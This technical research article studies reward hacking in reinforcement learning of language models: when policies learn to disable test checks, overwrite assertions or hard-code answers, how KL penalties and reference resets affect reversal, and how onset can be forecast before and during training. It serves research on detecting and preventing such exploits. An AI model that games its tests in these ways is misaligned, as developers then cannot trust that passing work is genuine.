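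The fine-tuning examples may also influence which exploit a model adopts. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included examples of cheating, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Both methods pass the test, so reward does not explain the difference. The models differ in size as well as training, but the result is consistent with policies amplifying whichever working exploit they happen to sample.

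### When hacking fails to appear

Negative results can also suggest that a model has trouble finding the exploit. The slow learning that EleutherAI, a research group, reported came mainly from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable grader. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

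The prompts that brought out hacking left the graders' rewards unchanged, which suggests that the obstacle was discovering the exploit. A fine-tuning experiment separates ability from inclination more clearly. After training on 13 types of exploit, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a different set when the prompt asked for exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen fell below 5%. A model can therefore be quite able to find an exploit but produce it too rarely in its ordinary output for reinforcement learning to pick it up.

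In a later project, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, the group replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on exploits, partly because this gave more predictable learning curves. The model exploited unfamiliar graders about 0.03% of the time at the first checkpoint and 61% of the time at the last one measured. The earliest exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits came after reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", but by checkpoint 44 the proportion had fallen to about one in six. If reinforcement learning works the same way, which this project did not test, a policy could start earning reward for an exploit before its reasoning mentions one.

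### The phase transitions of 2022

The phrase "phase transition" entered this subject largely through Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards. For each proxy, they increased the size of the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

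In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was average speed instead of average journey time. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which kept other traffic moving fast but stranded their passengers.

These results compare agents of different capacity, not one policy at different optimisation strengths. Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, but not λ. A larger network can represent or find strategies that a smaller one cannot, so a sudden change in behaviour as size increases is closer to discovery than to a crossover between two available routes. They also did not test whether the change sharpens as the system grows, as it would have to in a first-order transition. Their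 results support the term "phase transition" only in the sense that a small increase in capability can bring a large change in behaviour.

### Observations that separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to copy a policy shortly before the expected onset and add a few hundred rewarded exploits to one copy's training batches. If the exploit was already favoured but rare, its share should rise sharply and keep growing after the additions stop. If it was not yet favoured, its share should fall back. Lyu and colleagues did something similar by planting exploits before training, and saw one outcome on hard problems and the other on easy ones.

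In the table, a change in the favoured route means a policy that follows a tilt of rising strength.

| Observation | If discovery was late | If the favoured route changed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit starts ten times rarer but earns the same | The delay grows about tenfold | The delay grows by a fixed amount | Lyu and colleagues found a slope of −1.03, close to the inverse law |
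| A prompt or a few examples reveal the exploit | Hacking can go from absent to early | Onset moves forward slightly | Khalifa and colleagues and EleutherAI saw large effects |
| Several exploits are available | The one with the highest exposure spreads first | The one with the lowest crossover leads first | Exposure named the first exploit in all 12 main runs with exploitation |
| The exploit and a correct solution earn equal reward on the same prompt | The exploit can still take over | Their odds stay the same | Some models in *Countdown-Code* abandoned correct solutions |
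| Training continues at fixed strength after the route shares settle | Hacking can still appear | Nothing further changes | No direct test |
| The run is repeated with new random seeds | Onset varies widely if the exploit is very rare | Onset comes at the same strength | No test with very rare exploits |
| Extra exploit samples enter just before onset | The exploit takes off | Its share falls back | Planted exploits spread on hard problems but not on easy ones |

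## Testing whether tightening the KL penalty undoes the switch

If lowering β lets an exploit take over, raising it again would undo the switch for an ideal learner. Each β has a single optimum, the tilted distribution π_λ, which does not depend on what the policy did before. The learner cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum, because mixing a little of π_λ into any other policy raises the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. Genuine responses therefore keep some probability at the optimum, however weak the penalty.

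With a fixed reward and reference, the optimum switches routes at the same β whether β is rising or falling, even in a first-order transition. Any hysteresis, where the state depends on the path taken as well as the current setting, must therefore come from the learning process. It has four possible sources: the policy may rarely sample the route it has left, the objective may have local optima in the network's parameters, the reference may have changed, or the optimiser and stored data may carry old updates forward.

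### A loop that closes when the sweep slows

The two-route equation from the previous section needs one extra term for the penalty. Let q be the exploit's share, Δ its reward advantage and L its log-rarity, log(p_G/p_H). Then

d/dt log[q/(1 − q)] = 2q(1 − q) [Δ − β(log[q/(1 − q)] + L)].

The bracket is zero only at the tilted share. The share q rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above, so the policy always moves toward the tilted share. But the factor q(1 − q) makes this movement slow whenever one route is rare.

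This example uses Δ = 1 and an exploit with a reference share of 1%, which puts the crossover at β = 0.218. The policy first settles at β = 0.4, where exploits make up 11% of responses. β then falls steadily to 0.1 and rises back at the same speed. Integrating the equation numerically gives the following results.

| Time for each half of the cycle | β when exploits pass 50% | β when exploits fall back below 50% | Gap |
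|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.257 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.2173 | 0.2179 | 0.0006 |

For slow sweeps, the gap is about 4c/β*, where c is the speed at which β changes and β* is its value at the crossover. Sweeping ten times more slowly makes the loop about ten times narrower.

The return takes longer if the policy has spent a long time exploiting the grader. Suppose training continues with no penalty for 500 units after the exploit reaches 50%. The genuine share falls to 0.1%, and a penalty of β = 0.4 then needs about 160 units to bring it back to half. After 5,000 units without a penalty, the genuine share is 0.01% and the return takes about 1,200 units. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the general problem that policies of this kind can quickly become almost deterministic, which slows further learning. Sampling slows the return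 further, because a batch in which every response exploits the grader contains no genuine response to reinforce.

### Local optima and metastability

The second source of hysteresis would remain however slow the sweep. Water can stay liquid below zero degrees because forming a small ice crystal takes more energy at its surface than it releases in its interior. Only a crystal above a critical size grows, and the liquid is metastable until one forms by chance. This formation is called nucleation, and the wait for it rises exponentially with the energy barrier.

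The earlier Gaussian example, in which high scores come from either a genuine route or a more variable error route, shows what a comparable barrier would do to a policy. If the policy can move its average score m but can't divide its responses between the two routes, its best objective per part is m − βI(m), where I is the rate function. This objective has one peak on the genuine route, at m = 1/β, and another on the error route, at m = 4/β. Both peaks exist when β is between 0.5 and 2, with a valley between them at m = 2.

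A policy that only moves uphill would stay on the genuine route until β fell to 0.5, then stay on the error route until β rose to 2. The ideal tilt would switch at β = 1 in both directions. At that value, the valley between the peaks lies 0.5 nats per part below each peak. A process that had to cross the valley by chance would need on the order of exp(0.5n) attempts for n parts, or about 150 for 10 parts and 22,000 for 20.

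A policy that can mix the routes avoids the valley by moving probability directly from one route to the other. A language model can represent such mixtures, but its parameters constrain how it reaches them, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it will meet a barrier.

Barriers also appear in other kinds of learning. In *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021) study policies that choose continuous actions. In one test problem, a car sits between two hills, with a reward of 10 on one and 500 on the other, and a policy that explores too little stays at the smaller reward. They show that policies with light-tailed action distributions take exponentially long to leave a wide local optimum, while heavy-tailed ones take only polynomially long.

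In supervised learning, *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained while the weight penalty gradually changes with networks trained from scratch at each value. The networks trained from scratch lost accuracy at weaker penalties than the others, and near the transition only some of them reached the accurate state. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) attributes such hysteresis to several local minima in the loss, which training noise rarely lets a network escape. These results show that networks can be metastable, but because the penalty acts on the size of the weights, they don't establish that a KL penalty causes metastability.

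### Resetting the reference after hacking has begun

Resetting the reference makes the switch harder to undo by tightening the KL penalty. In the three-response example, a tilt of λ = 30 raises the share of responses that overwrite the tests to 80.1%. If the reference is still the original model, a strong enough penalty brings that share back towards 0.1%. But if a developer has since reset the reference to the current policy, tightening the penalty under the same reward only brings the share down towards 80.1%, and it stays above that for any finite β.

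The reset also reduces the KL penalty for further hacking. A policy that always overwrites the tests has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original reference but only 0.22 nats from the new one. *ARMOR* (2026) identifies this weakness in its own experiments, which use the best current model as the reference: a policy can collapse onto shortcuts with little KL penalty if the reference already contains them.

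Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference improved summaries. They reset it after a fixed number of steps and deliberately trained past the point where the reward stopped rising. If the model had started to exploit the reward, this schedule would build the exploit into the next reference. Anyone who may later want to reverse a change therefore has to keep the original reference and measure the restored penalty from it.

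The effects of optimiser state and replayed data usually fade sooner. Adam averages past gradients, so its first updates after a change in β still reflect the old setting. Stored responses in a replay buffer can keep reinforcing exploits until newer samples replace those responses. Clearing both the optimiser state and the buffer when β starts to rise removes these effects.

### How to run a two-way sweep

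The test needs an environment where a program can identify the exploit and where the exploit earns more reward than genuine work, because with equal rewards there is no crossover to test. The reward function and the reference distribution should stay fixed throughout.

1. Start at a β high enough for genuine responses to dominate, and wait for the route shares to settle.
2. Lower β in small steps, holding each value for a set number of updates, until the exploit dominates on most prompts.
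3. Raise β through the same values, with the same holding times.
4. Repeat the whole cycle at several speeds, for example with 100, 300 and 1,000 updates per value.
5. At several values of β inside the loop, train one copy from the original model and another from the hacked one until both settle.

The measurements at each value of β are the same as in a one-way sweep, and the KL divergence is always measured from the original reference. With ten values of β, the three speeds in step 4 take 28,000 updates per random seed, which is practical for a small model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* stresses that results vary a lot between runs, so several seeds are necessary.

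A policy that has stopped changing quickly may not have settled. A simple check is to train for longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended every run on an easy set of coding problems from 400 steps to 800 and found nearly identical hacking rates.

The four sources predict different results.

| Source of the loop | Effect of a slower sweep | Check |
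|---|---|---|
| Genuine responses are too rare to sample | The gap shrinks towards zero | A few added genuine responses start a recovery that continues without them |
| Local optima in the parameters | The gap levels off above zero | The two starting points settle in different states at the same β |
| The reference moved | The policy may never return | Measuring the penalty from the original reference restores the return |
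| Optimiser state or replayed data | The gap shrinks once each hold outlasts the stored data | Clearing both removes the gap |

The first two are easy to confuse, because a route with a share of one in a billion looks just as permanent as a local optimum. The added responses help to distinguish the two, but there should be only a few, since many could push the policy over a real barrier.

### The closest published sweep

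No one appears to have published a full two-way sweep of the KL penalty against a fixed, flawed grader. The nearest experiment, in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), concerns a different failure. Some methods train a model without correct answers by rewarding agreement among its own answers, and the model then tends to collapse onto one answer. An exploration term with coefficient c counters this by pulling the policy towards equal probabilities.

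For n possible answers and a reward equal to the probability that another sample agrees, they prove that a collapsed state with a share M on its leading answer satisfies

c = [n/(n − 1)] M(1 − M)

and is stable only when M exceeds one half. Such states therefore exist up to c = n/[4(n − 1)], while the uniform policy is stable above c = 1/n. With ten answers and a correction for groups of 16 samples, both states are stable between 0.0875 and 0.2431.

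Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They changed c gradually over 900 steps, upwards from a collapsed model and downwards from one that spread its answers widely. On the way up, the model left the collapsed state at c = 0.2431 in three seeds and at 0.2396 in the fourth. On the way down, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119. The loop was 0.12 to 0.14 wide, which covers most of the predicted range.

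This is good evidence that training a language model can produce hysteresis, but the reason for it doesn't carry over to a fixed grader. The proof of a single optimum doesn't cover the agreement reward, which depends on the policy and rises for an answer as the model favours that answer more. The experiment also had no penalty for moving away from a reference model and used only one ramp speed.

The choice of optimiser also matters when planning a sweep. Hwang and Hwang trained a small network to choose among 256 ordered actions, starting from the spread-out state at c = 0.18, where both states were stable. With AdamW, 81% of the test cases collapsed, but with plain gradient descent none did. AdamW keeps taking steps of a similar size when the gradient is mostly noise, which helps the policy escape the spread-out state.

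Dividing the reward signal, but not the exploration term, by the standard deviation within each group removed the loop in the same network. GRPO likewise divides the reward but not the KL penalty. In language-model runs with this division and a majority-vote reward, one seed produced a loop 0.39 wide and the other produced none. One GRPO run without a loop would therefore be weak evidence about whether other algorithms, or even other seeds, produce one.

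### A strict penalty that is later relaxed

A developer might instead begin with a strict penalty and relax it later, hoping that the strict stage makes the policy less likely to hack the reward. If the second stage reaches its exact optimum, the first has no lasting effect. In a real run, the first stage changes where the second one starts, and it can move that starting point either toward or away from reward hacking.

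In the three-route example, training to the optimum at β = 0.2 raises the exploit's share of responses from one in ten million to 2%, so a batch of 256 responses already contains about five exploits when the penalty is later relaxed. Policy-gradient training may have the opposite effect, because without a penalty it at first made the exploit in that example far rarer.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that stricter early training led to more hacking later. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, with penalty coefficients of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then trained each version online on grade-school mathematics against the average score of three small reward models, and compared that score with accuracy. Their measure of hacking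 damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward had grown more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the least to the most strict version, and hacking also began earliest in the strictest one.

The evidence is weak even for that claim. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy reward and accuracy was negative for most of the training and fell as low as −3 million in the least strict version, which suggests that it was divided by a starting reward close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that the strictly trained policies lost variety, but the three versions had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), at 0.81 to 0.82. In their appendix, they also derive an entropy that rises with strictness, which contradicts this explanation.

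The experiment is even weaker evidence about hysteresis. The online stage also had a penalty, with a coefficient proportional to the first-stage one, so the version with the strongest penalty in the first stage also had the strongest penalty online. Each version also used its own first-stage policy as the new reference. No run relaxed a penalty while holding everything else fixed, and none restored a penalty after relaxing it. A proper test would give all three versions the same online penalty and the same reference.

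### Whether hacking recedes after a repair

Several experiments repair something other than the KL penalty, with mixed results. The clearest failure to recover is in Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trained agents on household tasks in a text-based world. Besides the reward for finishing a task, the agents earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. GRPO's rescaling magnified this bonus whenever every attempt in a group failed. The agents settled into behaviour that was perfectly predictable and never completed a task.

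Wang tried three ways to reverse the collapse. Another 120 training steps under the same reward did not help. In a second run, the bonus shrank gradually to zero, but the agent had already begun to collapse and did not recover in roughly 30 steps with almost no bonus. In a third, Wang removed the rescaling 70 steps into the collapse, and the success rate was still zero at all 11 later checkpoints. However, when the bonus reached zero before the decline began, the agent finished with a success rate of about 40%, compared with 49.5% for an agent that never had the bonus.

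Rare sampling of successes is a likely explanation, since a group with no successes contains nothing for the task reward to reinforce. The runs after each repair were too short to show that the collapse was permanent. A different recipe taught prediction through a separate loss instead of a bonus. Under that recipe, one 8-billion-parameter model scored zero at three consecutive evaluations and then climbed to 72% without intervention, while another stayed at zero for 130 steps.

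Policies that still sample honest solutions seem easier to repair. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues took the model most prone to hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on tainted examples, and subtracted 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward whenever they detected cheating. Hacking stayed below 20%, and true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. But cheating was still rare when reinforcement learning began, so the penalties mainly stopped it from spreading, and the runs do not show whether a penalty would remove an exploit that already dominated.

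A repair that covers only some exploits can push a policy towards others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies penalised only for hacks that a detector could recognise converged on hacks that it missed. Wu and Tang's models shifted similarly, from a form of test rewriting that failed to one that worked.

Retraining from scratch avoids the question of hysteresis. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected rewards in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic, and they behaved close to optimally in all three. In the blood-sugar task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. These policies had never exploited the old reward, so the decline points to a remaining flaw in the new one.

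## Forecasting the onset of reward hacking before training

Hacking can be hard to reverse once honest responses are rare, so a forecast is most useful before training starts. At that point a developer has only the reference policy, the grader and the planned settings. The developer can reweight samples from the reference policy, estimate the probability of a particular exploit, or simulate the run. Reweighting and probability estimates help to predict the optimisation strength at which an exploit becomes dominant, but only simulation directly predicts the training step at which this happens.

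### Reweighting samples from the reference policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed their frontier from an identity that holds for any score s(y), including scores that training does not optimise:

E_λ[s] − E₀[s] = Cov₀(s, exp(λr) / E₀[exp(λr)]).

The subscript 0 means an average over the reference policy, and the subscript λ means an average over the tilted distribution. The developer estimates the right-hand side from reference samples by taking the weighted average of s, with weights proportional to exp(λr), and subtracting the unweighted average of s. The same samples give the KL divergence, which is λ times the weighted average reward minus the logarithm of the unweighted average of exp(λr).

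If s is a trusted judge's score, the identity gives the change in true quality. If s is 1 for responses that use an exploit and 0 for all others, the identity gives the change in the share of responses that use it. The same set of samples works for every value of λ.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates of reward gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. But an estimate can settle on the wrong value. In the three-route example, the exploit has a reference probability of 10⁻⁷, so a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99.9% chance of containing no exploits. At λ = 7, the estimator would then forecast 99% genuine solutions and an average reward of 0.99, when the true figures are 45% and 2.09. Doubling the sample would hardly change the forecast, and a confidence interval from resampling the same data would be misleadingly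 narrow. If the sample did contain one exploit, its estimated probability would be 10⁻⁴, which would put the crossover at λ = 3.5 instead of 6.9.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit of probability p at least once, a developer needs about log(20)/p samples, or 3 × 10⁷ when p = 10⁻⁷. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or 10⁹. If the exploit works equally well on 1,000 prompts, the developer can spread the 3 × 10⁷ samples over all of them, but if it works on only one, the developer has to draw that many from that prompt alone.

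Even with enough samples, the forecast describes the tilted distribution, which training may never reach, and it has no time axis.

### Estimating the probability of a named exploit

Drawing thirty million responses to find one exploit is wasteful if someone already knows what the exploit looks like. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling. It used small transformers that always output the most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would produce a given token. The best method searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating from it worked less well, but still better than random sampling.

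Reinforcement learning calls for a different probability, because the training prompts are known and the responses vary. The same correction, called importance sampling, still applies. The developer draws N responses from a second model q that uses the exploit often, and weights each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

p ≈ (1/N) Σ h(y) π₀(y)/q(y),

where h(y) is 1 if the response uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every form of the exploit that π₀ can. It is reliable at a modest sample size only if q makes all the important forms more common by similar factors.

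*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) obtains q by steering, adding a vector to the model's internal activations that shifts it towards unsafe answers. With 500 samples, this method could estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, examples of the behaviour and a judge to recognise it.

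The wording of a prompt can also change these probabilities by many orders of magnitude. For one harmful question, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the highest estimate among 25 paraphrases was 0.0015. The first estimate is too small to check by direct sampling. Even so, an exploit's probability on a few prompts is a poor guide to its probability on the rest of the training set.

To reach rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) trains q instead of steering it. It adjusts the original model's weights to increase a differentiable signal related to the event, such as the log-probability of a key token. A KL penalty discourages q from collapsing onto a few easy forms of the event. The method needs no examples of the event, but someone has to define the event and choose the signal.

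The method was tested mainly on whether a given token appears anywhere in the output, because the model's next-token probabilities provide accurate reference values for such events. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, each estimate used 128 samples drawn after training q. On average, 95% of the estimates for an event were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value. For probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train q. Rewriting a test file is much more complicated than producing one token, so these figures are probably optimistic for exploits.

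If q never produces some form of the exploit, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error will not be visible in the samples. For example, a q trained to overwrite assertions might never learn to exit the program before the tests run. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar model with a loss that penalises missing forms. Yang and colleagues decided against a penalty with the same aim because it depends most on responses that q rarely samples, so it is hard to measure when q's coverage is poor.

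Zhao and colleagues also use a weighting scheme that could extend the covariance estimator to rare exploits. The developer would sample responses from q, weight each response y by π₀(y) exp(λr)/q(y), and rescale the weights to sum to one. Weighted averages over the samples then estimate averages under the tilted distribution, including the contribution of any exploit that q produces.

### Other estimates of rare behaviour

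Some methods work without access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, they keep the prompts that gave the longest answers, vary them, and repeat with a higher threshold. They multiply the conditional probabilities to get the estimate, so three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate.

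The probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues create by mapping random vectors to tokens. The model also answers each prompt deterministically, whereas during training it samples different responses to the same prompt. Splitting is hard to apply to reward hacking because it needs a score that rises as responses approach the event. Length provides such a score, but a half-finished attempt to disable a test usually receives no reward.

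*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisits Wu and Hilton's problem with target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more between targets. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. In a forecast of reward hacking, an estimate of zero would place the crossover at infinite optimisation strength, so an overestimate is the safer error.

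In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one. They measure the probability of a harmful output on each prompt and fit a trend to the ten highest values. In their model, the negative logarithm of the probability on the worst of n prompts falls as a power of n. Suppose an exploit has probability 10⁻⁶ on the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ on the worst in 1,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase in n would reduce it by a third again, to about 2.7, so the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.002.

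Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would elicit such information. The forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were large. For reward hacking, the method could indicate whether a large training set is likely to contain prompts on which the policy already uses an exploit fairly often. It requires the small and large sets to come from the same distribution, and the forecast applies only to the policy measured, which training then changes.

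Errors of this size matter much less when forecasting the crossover λ than when forecasting when hacking will begin during training. In the three-route example, an error of 1.2 orders of magnitude in the exploit's probability moves the crossover from λ = 6.9 to between 5.5 and 8.3. Under policy gradient, however, the delay before hacking begins is roughly inversely proportional to that probability, so the same error changes the forecast delay by a factor of 16.

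### Simulating the training run

*SimHack* forecasts onset by simulating the model's behaviour instead of its parameters. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities of three classes of response: correct, hacking and other. The initial probabilities come from samples of the untrained policy. The simulation follows the planned training recipe, which consists of the initial policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. At each simulated step, the recipe determines which prompts to use and how many responses to draw for each. The simulator draws the responses at random and then updates the probabilities.

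The update imitates GRPO by giving each response a rescaled advantage. The simulator combines the advantages of the correct and hacking responses into two learned coefficients, A and b, for each prompt and each of these two classes. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a class relative to "other". The update is

g = AΔ + b
M ← cM + (1 − c)g
Δ ← Δ + ρM,

where M is a running average of past updates, c is a learned constant and ρ follows the learning-rate schedule. A amplifies or reduces changes that have already happened. Through b, a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more common on another, which is how the simulator represents the effect of shared parameters.

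The developers fit the coefficients to a few real runs, called reference runs, by maximising the likelihood of the behaviour observed at each step. They can then simulate other recipes on the same prompts.

The dataset contains 325 GRPO runs covering 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million responses from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In 305 of the runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the other 20, the flawed check used only the examples shown in the prompt, so hard-coded answers could pass.

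Onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. For runs that never reach half, onset is the last step of training. In the first environment, hacking includes failed attempts and working solutions with deliberately weak tests, so the definition is broader than the one in *Countdown-Code*.

### How accurate the simulated onsets are

In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and forecast the onset for the larger model under eight recipes, which varied the prompt order, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate. Each of the eight had ten real runs. The developers repeatedly split these into two groups of five, using one as the target and the other as a rival forecast.

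| | *SimHack* | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can forecast better than real runs here because the median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator generates 100 trajectories per recipe. The target is also noisy. If medians behaved like means, a forecast equal to the average of all ten runs would still have half the error of the five-run forecast, or about 12%. The simulator's error is therefore close to the smallest this test could reveal.

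Two details weaken the result. For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both forecasts have zero error, as they would if no run reached onset and every run was assigned the last step as its onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The advantage also nearly disappears for the 20th percentile, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over.

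The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 GPU-hours each. The simulations need almost no compute, but measuring the initial probabilities adds to the total. For this, the developers sampled 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems. That is about 20 times as many responses as an average run of the larger model generates at the default batch size, though the sampling involved no gradient updates.

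They also used the simulator to compare prompt orders. From a set of orders designed by hand to delay hacking, they ran the four with the best forecasts. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four baseline orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The rank correlation between forecast and real onset across all eight orders was 0.79. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank recipes. It doesn't show how much of the delay came from using the simulator to choose orders, because the comparison included none of the hand-designed orders that the simulator had ranked lower.

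### Why a higher initial rate need not mean an earlier onset

In *SimHack*, one policy hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach onset. In the exposure experiment of Lyu and colleagues, the exploit with the highest exposure always spread first. These results need not conflict, because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a single run, where the learning rate, the batch size and the competition from correct answers were the same for all of them. Any of these can differ between policies and recipes.

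Under the policy-gradient formula, an exploit that starts at a lower rate can have an earlier onset if its reward advantage is larger. An exploit that starts at 1% of responses and scores 0.3 more than the alternative takes 180 units of time to reach half of responses. One that starts at 0.5% but scores 0.9 more takes 116. The second exploit's advantage could be larger because its policy solves fewer problems honestly.

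The two measurements also differ because exposure counts only the exploits that the grader accepts, whereas the initial hacking rate includes failed attempts. Production rates alone were a poor predictor in Lyu and colleagues' experiment too.

The two approaches give consistent results where they overlap. Raising the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 quadruples the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, and in the *SimHack* runs hacking tended to start earlier with more responses per prompt. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems then came together late in training, when few correct solutions competed with the exploit.

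The forecast still requires the initial rate, because the simulator starts from the rate on each prompt. If none of the samples for a prompt contain the exploit, the simulator substitutes a small positive number for the rate. For a very rare exploit, the forecast could depend heavily on this arbitrary number. Even the million initial samples would have only about a 10% chance of containing an exploit with probability 10⁻⁷.

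### Choosing a forecast

| Situation | Suitable procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit appears several times in an affordable sample, and a pilot run follows the tilted distribution | Reweighting | No forecast of timing |
| Someone can describe the exploit, but it is too rare to sample | Importance sampling, followed by the crossover formula | Forms of the exploit that q never produces |
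| The developer plans many runs on the same prompts and can detect the hacks | Simulation | Exploits outside the detector's definition |
| The developer plans one run in a new environment | An order-of-magnitude estimate of the exploit's probability, with monitoring during the run | A very uncertain onset |

None of these procedures can forecast an exploit that nobody has listed and that no sample contains. If we define hacking as any response that the grader accepts and a trusted judge rejects, we don't need to describe the exploit. Reweighting can then count an unfamiliar exploit, but only if it is in the sample. Importance sampling can use the same definition, but samples from q will tend to contain only the forms that q's training signal favours. In the simulator, an exploit that the detector missed would count as "other", or as "correct" if it also passed the held-out tests.

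A clean sample still gives a lower bound on the crossover described earlier, even for an exploit that nobody has listed. With thirty million clean responses, the genuine route from the three-route example and a maximum score of 3, the bound is λ = 6.9. This bound applies only to the tilted distribution, not to ordinary training.

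## Warning signs during training

A forecast made before training relies on samples that may not contain the exploit. During training, each step produces responses from an updated policy, so an exploit that was too rare to measure can become measurable before it dominates. The amount of warning depends on whether the policy follows the reward-tilted distribution as optimisation strength increases or slowly amplifies an exploit it has just found.

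### What a tilted policy does before the switch

Suppose that the policy follows a tilt, that q is the exploit's share of responses, and that the exploit scores Δ = r_H − r_G more than the genuine route. As described earlier, the log-odds of the exploit against the genuine route then rise by Δ for each unit of λ, and the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance. The gap between the two routes adds

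q(1 − q)Δ²

to that variance. The variance itself rises at a rate equal to the reward's third central moment, which determines its skewness (how lopsided the distribution is). If both routes have the same symmetrical spread, this moment is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)Δ³. A rare, high-scoring exploit gives the rewards a long upper tail, so skewness is positive before the crossover and falls back to zero when the routes are equal.

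The table uses Δ = 2 and a normal spread with standard deviation 0.5 within each route.

| Units of λ before the crossover | Exploit's share | Log-odds | Variance of reward | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | −6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.8% | −4 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 12% | −2 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

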